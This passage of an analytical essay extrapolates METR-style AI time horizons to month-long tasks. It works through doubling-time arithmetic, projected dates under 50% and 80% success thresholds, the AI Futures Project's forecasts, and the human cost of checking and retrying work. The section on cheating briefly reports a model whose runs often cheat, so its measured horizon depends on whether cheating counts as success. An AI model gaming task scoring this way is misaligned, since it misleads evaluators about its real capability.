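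But the delay becomes a larger part of the remaining wait as models approach a month-long horizon. When OpenAI released o3, the 50% horizon was 6.5 doublings short of a month, and the stricter threshold added 2.3, which made the wait about a third longer. From a 50% horizon of 40 hours, only 2.1 doublings remain, so adding the same 2.3 more than doubles the wait.

#### If the 80% horizon grows more slowly

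The simple rule assumes that both horizons have the same doubling time. If they don't, the delay has a second part:

delay = D₈₀ × log₂(k) + (D₈₀ − D₅₀) × log₂(167 / h₅₀)

Here D₅₀ and D₈₀ are the doubling times at the two thresholds, h₅₀ is today's 50% horizon in hours, and k is today's horizon ratio. The second part grows with the distance to the target, because the 80% horizon falls further behind the 50% horizon with every doubling.

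For example, suppose the 50% horizon is 16 hours, five times the 80% horizon, and the doubling times are 4.0 months at 50% and 4.8 months at 80%. The 80% horizon would then reach month-long tasks about 14 months after the 50% horizon, compared with 9 months if both doubled every 4.0 months. For a task of a year, or about 2,000 working hours, the delay would be about 17 months.

The delay for a month-long task would grow to 28 months if the 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 months and the 80% horizon every 7. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* thought that the 80% horizon had returned to its older, slower trend after o3. Others suspected that noise had inflated the newest 50% horizons, which would make the two trends seem to separate when they hadn't.

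### Dates from the newest horizons

The newest horizons are a poor basis for exact dates. The 16 hours for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, and the work week for GPT-6 Astra is a third-hand figure with no stated success rate. The table treats them as 50% horizons of 16 and 40 hours.

The table's 80% horizons are the 50% horizons divided by 5, or 3.2 hours for Mythos Preview and 8 hours for Astra. For the stricter pass criterion, the table divides the 50% horizons by 7, the factor by which maintainers' review reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon. The count starts in May 2026 for Mythos Preview and in September 2026 for Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that month. All the dates are calculated from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

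| Requirement for a month-long task | From Mythos Preview, D = 3.6 months | From Mythos Preview, D = 7 months | From Astra, D = 3.6 months | From Astra, D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, automatic scoring | 12 months (May 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) | 7 months (April 2027) | 14 months (November 2027) |
| 80% success, automatic scoring | 21 months (February 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) | 16 months (January 2028) | 31 months (April 2029) |
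| 50% success, maintainers' review | 22 months (March 2028) | 43 months (December 2029) | 18 months (March 2028) | 34 months (July 2029) |

At the faster rate, the two starting points give nearly the same dates, because extrapolating from Mythos Preview with a doubling every 3.6 months gives a time horizon close to Astra's 40 hours by September. At the slower rate, the dates differ by about five or six months.

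Whether the doubling time or the success threshold moves the date more varies by column. In projections from Mythos Preview, a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 delays the 50% date by a year. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by nine months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. Together, the slower rate and the higher threshold delay the date by more than two years, even though the projections start from the same measurement.

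Errors in the starting horizon also move the date. The METR chart that Naam shows puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours instead of 3.2, which would bring its 80% dates forward by one to two months. The uncertainty about a single model can be much larger. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, which is 13 months at the faster rate and 26 at the slower.

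The penalty for maintainers' review is also uncertain. The corrected penalty of about 3 would make the date in the bottom row about four months earlier at the faster rate and nine months earlier at the slower rate.

#### Combining a higher threshold with stricter review

Adding the delay for 80 percent success to the delay for human review gives the wrong total. If reviewers reject one passing run in ten, a model needs to pass the automatic tests 89 percent of the time for reviewers to accept 80 percent of its runs. With a horizon ratio of 5, the horizon at 89 percent is about 11 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, and the combined delay is about 13 months at the faster rate.

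Maintainers in METR's study rejected more than 20 percent of the runs that passed. At that rejection rate, models would not reach 80 percent success by review even if every run passed, so there is no date for that threshold unless reviewers accept more of newer models' work.

#### Cheating and real work

For a model that cheats often, the date can depend almost entirely on how those runs are scored. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the 167-hour mark in June 2026. If it counts as failure, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, and the almost four doublings still needed would take 14 or 27 months, depending on the doubling time.

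Data from real work give later dates. The shared-slope estimate from OpenAI's research tasks puts the 50% horizon at about 2.5 hours in October 2026, which is six doublings short of a month. The horizon would reach a month in August 2028 at the faster rate and in April 2030 at the slower. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long its own staff would take, its month-long tasks are more demanding than METR's.

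### If growth speeds up or slows down

If the growth rate changes, only the rate between the 50% and 80% dates affects the delay between them. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months until it reaches a month in May 2027, and growth then slows to a doubling every seven months. The 80% horizon still has 2.3 doublings to go, so it reaches a month in about September 2028, rather than in early 2028 as it would have without the slowdown.

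*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* describes such a slowdown as likely in 2026 or 2027, perhaps back to one doubling every seven months. Its author argues that AI companies have raised horizons quickly by spending more on reinforcement learning, and that further increases in spending will be harder once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budgets. If the fast pace lasted through 2027, the author expects horizons of about six months of work in early 2028. With a ratio of 5 between the 50% and 80% horizons, the 80% horizon would then be a little over a month.

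The February 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives a more formal comparison by extending three growth curves to the month-long mark. The exponential curve grows steadily, the quadratic curve accelerates, and the power-law curve could have accelerated or slowed but also turned out to accelerate. A fourth model, in which ability levels off, almost never reaches a month.

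| Growth | 50% success | 80% success, typical task | 80% success, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |

With steady growth, requiring 80 percent success on a typical task delays the date for month-long tasks by five months, and requiring it on a random task delays the date by 25 months. With quadratic growth, the delays are 3 and 14 months, because horizons are growing faster by the time they approach a month. The reanalysis gives a doubling time of 4.3 months for the steady case, so METR's usual ratio of 5 would mean a delay of about ten months, which is between the delays for typical and random tasks.

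The delays also shrink for more distant targets if growth keeps accelerating. On the quadratic curve, the wait between 50 and 80 percent success on a random task is 14 months when tasks are a month long and 12 months when they are 125 years long. The shape of growth matters far more at that distance. The steady and quadratic curves give dates for 50 percent success on a 125-year task that are more than two and a half years apart.

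These dates seem to use a calendar month of about 720 hours. The trend doubles about 7.9 times between November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and September 2028. A target of 167 hours would put the trend at about 42 minutes in November 2025, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was over five hours. A target of 720 hours would put it at about three hours, which is much closer.

If so, switching to a working month would bring the steady dates forward by 2.1 doublings, or about nine months, putting the 50% date around December 2027. The definition of "a month" can matter about as much as the choice between a 50% and an 80% success threshold.

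The reanalysis also gives uncertainty ranges, such as March 2028 to May 2029 for the steady 50% date. Its author warns that all the ranges are too narrow because the calculation treats METR's task lengths as exact.

### Which threshold forecasters use

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has used a much stricter requirement than success on half of month-long tasks. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. They define this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median requirement for this was an 80% horizon of three years until April 2026, when he reduced it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

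A work year is twelve months of 167 hours, or about 2,000 hours. Lengthening the horizon from a month to a year takes 3.6 doublings, and raising the success threshold from 50% to 80% takes another 2.3. Kokotajlo's revised requirement is therefore about six doublings beyond a 50% horizon of one month, or two years at his estimated doubling time of four months.

In the same update, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. Assuming constant growth from there, the shorter doubling time alone would have made the date for a three-year horizon about 18 months earlier. Cutting the requirement from three years to one would have made it another six months earlier.

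At a constant growth rate, the horizon would still not reach one year until about September 2029. That is more than a year after Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 for the automated coder, so his forecast presumably relies on growth speeding up. Eli Lifland, who assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, had a median of mid-2030. Both had moved their medians more than a year earlier in the three months since the group published its model.

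By August, the group had become less confident in using the time horizon to set the date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, which can change the predicted date a great deal. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and they also use the companies' revenue.

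This objection seems right. An error of a factor of ten in the required horizon shifts the forecast date as much as any error in the threshold, and forecasters have little evidence to reduce it. Measuring the speedup avoids having to decide which horizon is long enough, but it has its own version of the pass-criterion problem because the estimates come partly from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

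The group's latest forecast is much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a commentary on the new forecasts.

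The main reason for the change was a report about Anthropic, not a new time horizon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, this had less than a 4 percent chance of happening so soon.

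The simple models in their update extrapolate quantities such as research judgement, the speedup engineers report, and the share of Anthropic's work that AI does. None of them extrapolates a 50% or 80% horizon, so the choice of threshold affects these forecasts much less directly than it affected the April forecast. Most give dates in the second half of 2027, while extrapolating the reported speedup gives mid-2028.

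Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind the change because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees that the date has moved closer but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. It warns that when growth is accelerating, small errors in the rate can produce very different dates.

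### When half of month-long tasks is enough

An AI with a 50% horizon of one month would fail about half of month-long tasks, so it would not have automated month-long work. Someone would still have to find out which attempts succeeded, then repeat or finish the rest. How much human labour remains depends on how long it takes to check the results.

Suppose a person needs v hours to check an attempt at a task that would take them L hours, and the model succeeds with probability p. If failures are random, the person can rerun the model until an attempt passes, which takes 1/p attempts and v/p hours of checking on average. If the model always fails the same tasks, retrying doesn't help and the person has to do those tasks themselves, so they spend an average of v + (1 − p)L hours per task.

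The table shows the human hours per 167-hour task. It excludes the cost of running the model and assumes that the check always catches a failure.

| Time to check one attempt | Success rate | Human hours if retries work | Human hours if retries never work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 16 | 92 |
| 8 hours | 80% | 10 | 41 |
| 80 hours | 50% | 160 | 164 |
| 80 hours | 80% | 100 | 113 |

If a check takes one day, a model that succeeds half the time saves at least 45 percent of the labour on a month-long task, and over 90 percent if retries work. If a check takes two weeks, the model saves almost nothing. Whether or not retries work, using the model saves time only if its success rate p is greater than v/L, where v is the time for a check and L is the time for the task.

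Software is one of the easier fields to check, as one commenter on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* pointed out, and backups can make many mistakes reversible. But checking a month of software work may mean reading thousands of lines of code. The commenter added that a high success rate also matters when an attempt is expensive even if it succeeds, as with moving a large ship.

If nobody checks the work, the required success rate depends on how long failures take to fix. Suppose each delegated task saves a person L hours, but a failure takes F hours to find and repair later. Delegating then saves time on average only if the model's success rate, p, is greater than 1 − L/F. The model needs to succeed more than 80 percent of the time when F is five times L, and more than 98 percent of the time when F is 50 times L.

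Retries can also make up for a lower success rate per attempt. If failures are independent, a model that succeeds on 42% of attempts has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The next table gives dates for several requirements relative to the 50% date, using a logistic curve with a horizon ratio of 5.

| Requirement | Success rate needed on each attempt | Date if D is 3.6 months | Date if D is 7 months |
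|---|---|---|---|
| One success in five is enough | 20% | 8 months earlier | 16 months earlier |
| 80% success within three checked attempts | 42% | 2 months earlier | 4 months earlier |
| 80% success on one attempt | 80% | 8 months later | 16 months later |
| 95% success on one attempt | 95% | 18 months later | 35 months later |
| 98% success on one attempt | 98% | 23 months later | 46 months later |

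At the faster rate, a reliable check and two retries bring the date for 80 percent success forward by about ten months. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every task, which was not true of GPT-5. The estimates in the rows for 95 and 98 percent are much less certain than the others.

By the same arithmetic, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed on about 23% of month-long tasks. If Astra's reported horizon is right and extends to tasks this long, the relevant date may already have passed for someone who can check a month's work in an afternoon and is willing to pay for several attempts.

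Few month-long jobs fit that description. Lee observes that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, require dealing with other people, and have goals that change during the work. If a project consists of three month-long tasks that each depend on the previous one, and nobody checks the work in between, a model that succeeds on half of the tasks completes the project about 13 percent of the time. With 80 percent success on each task, it does so about half the time.
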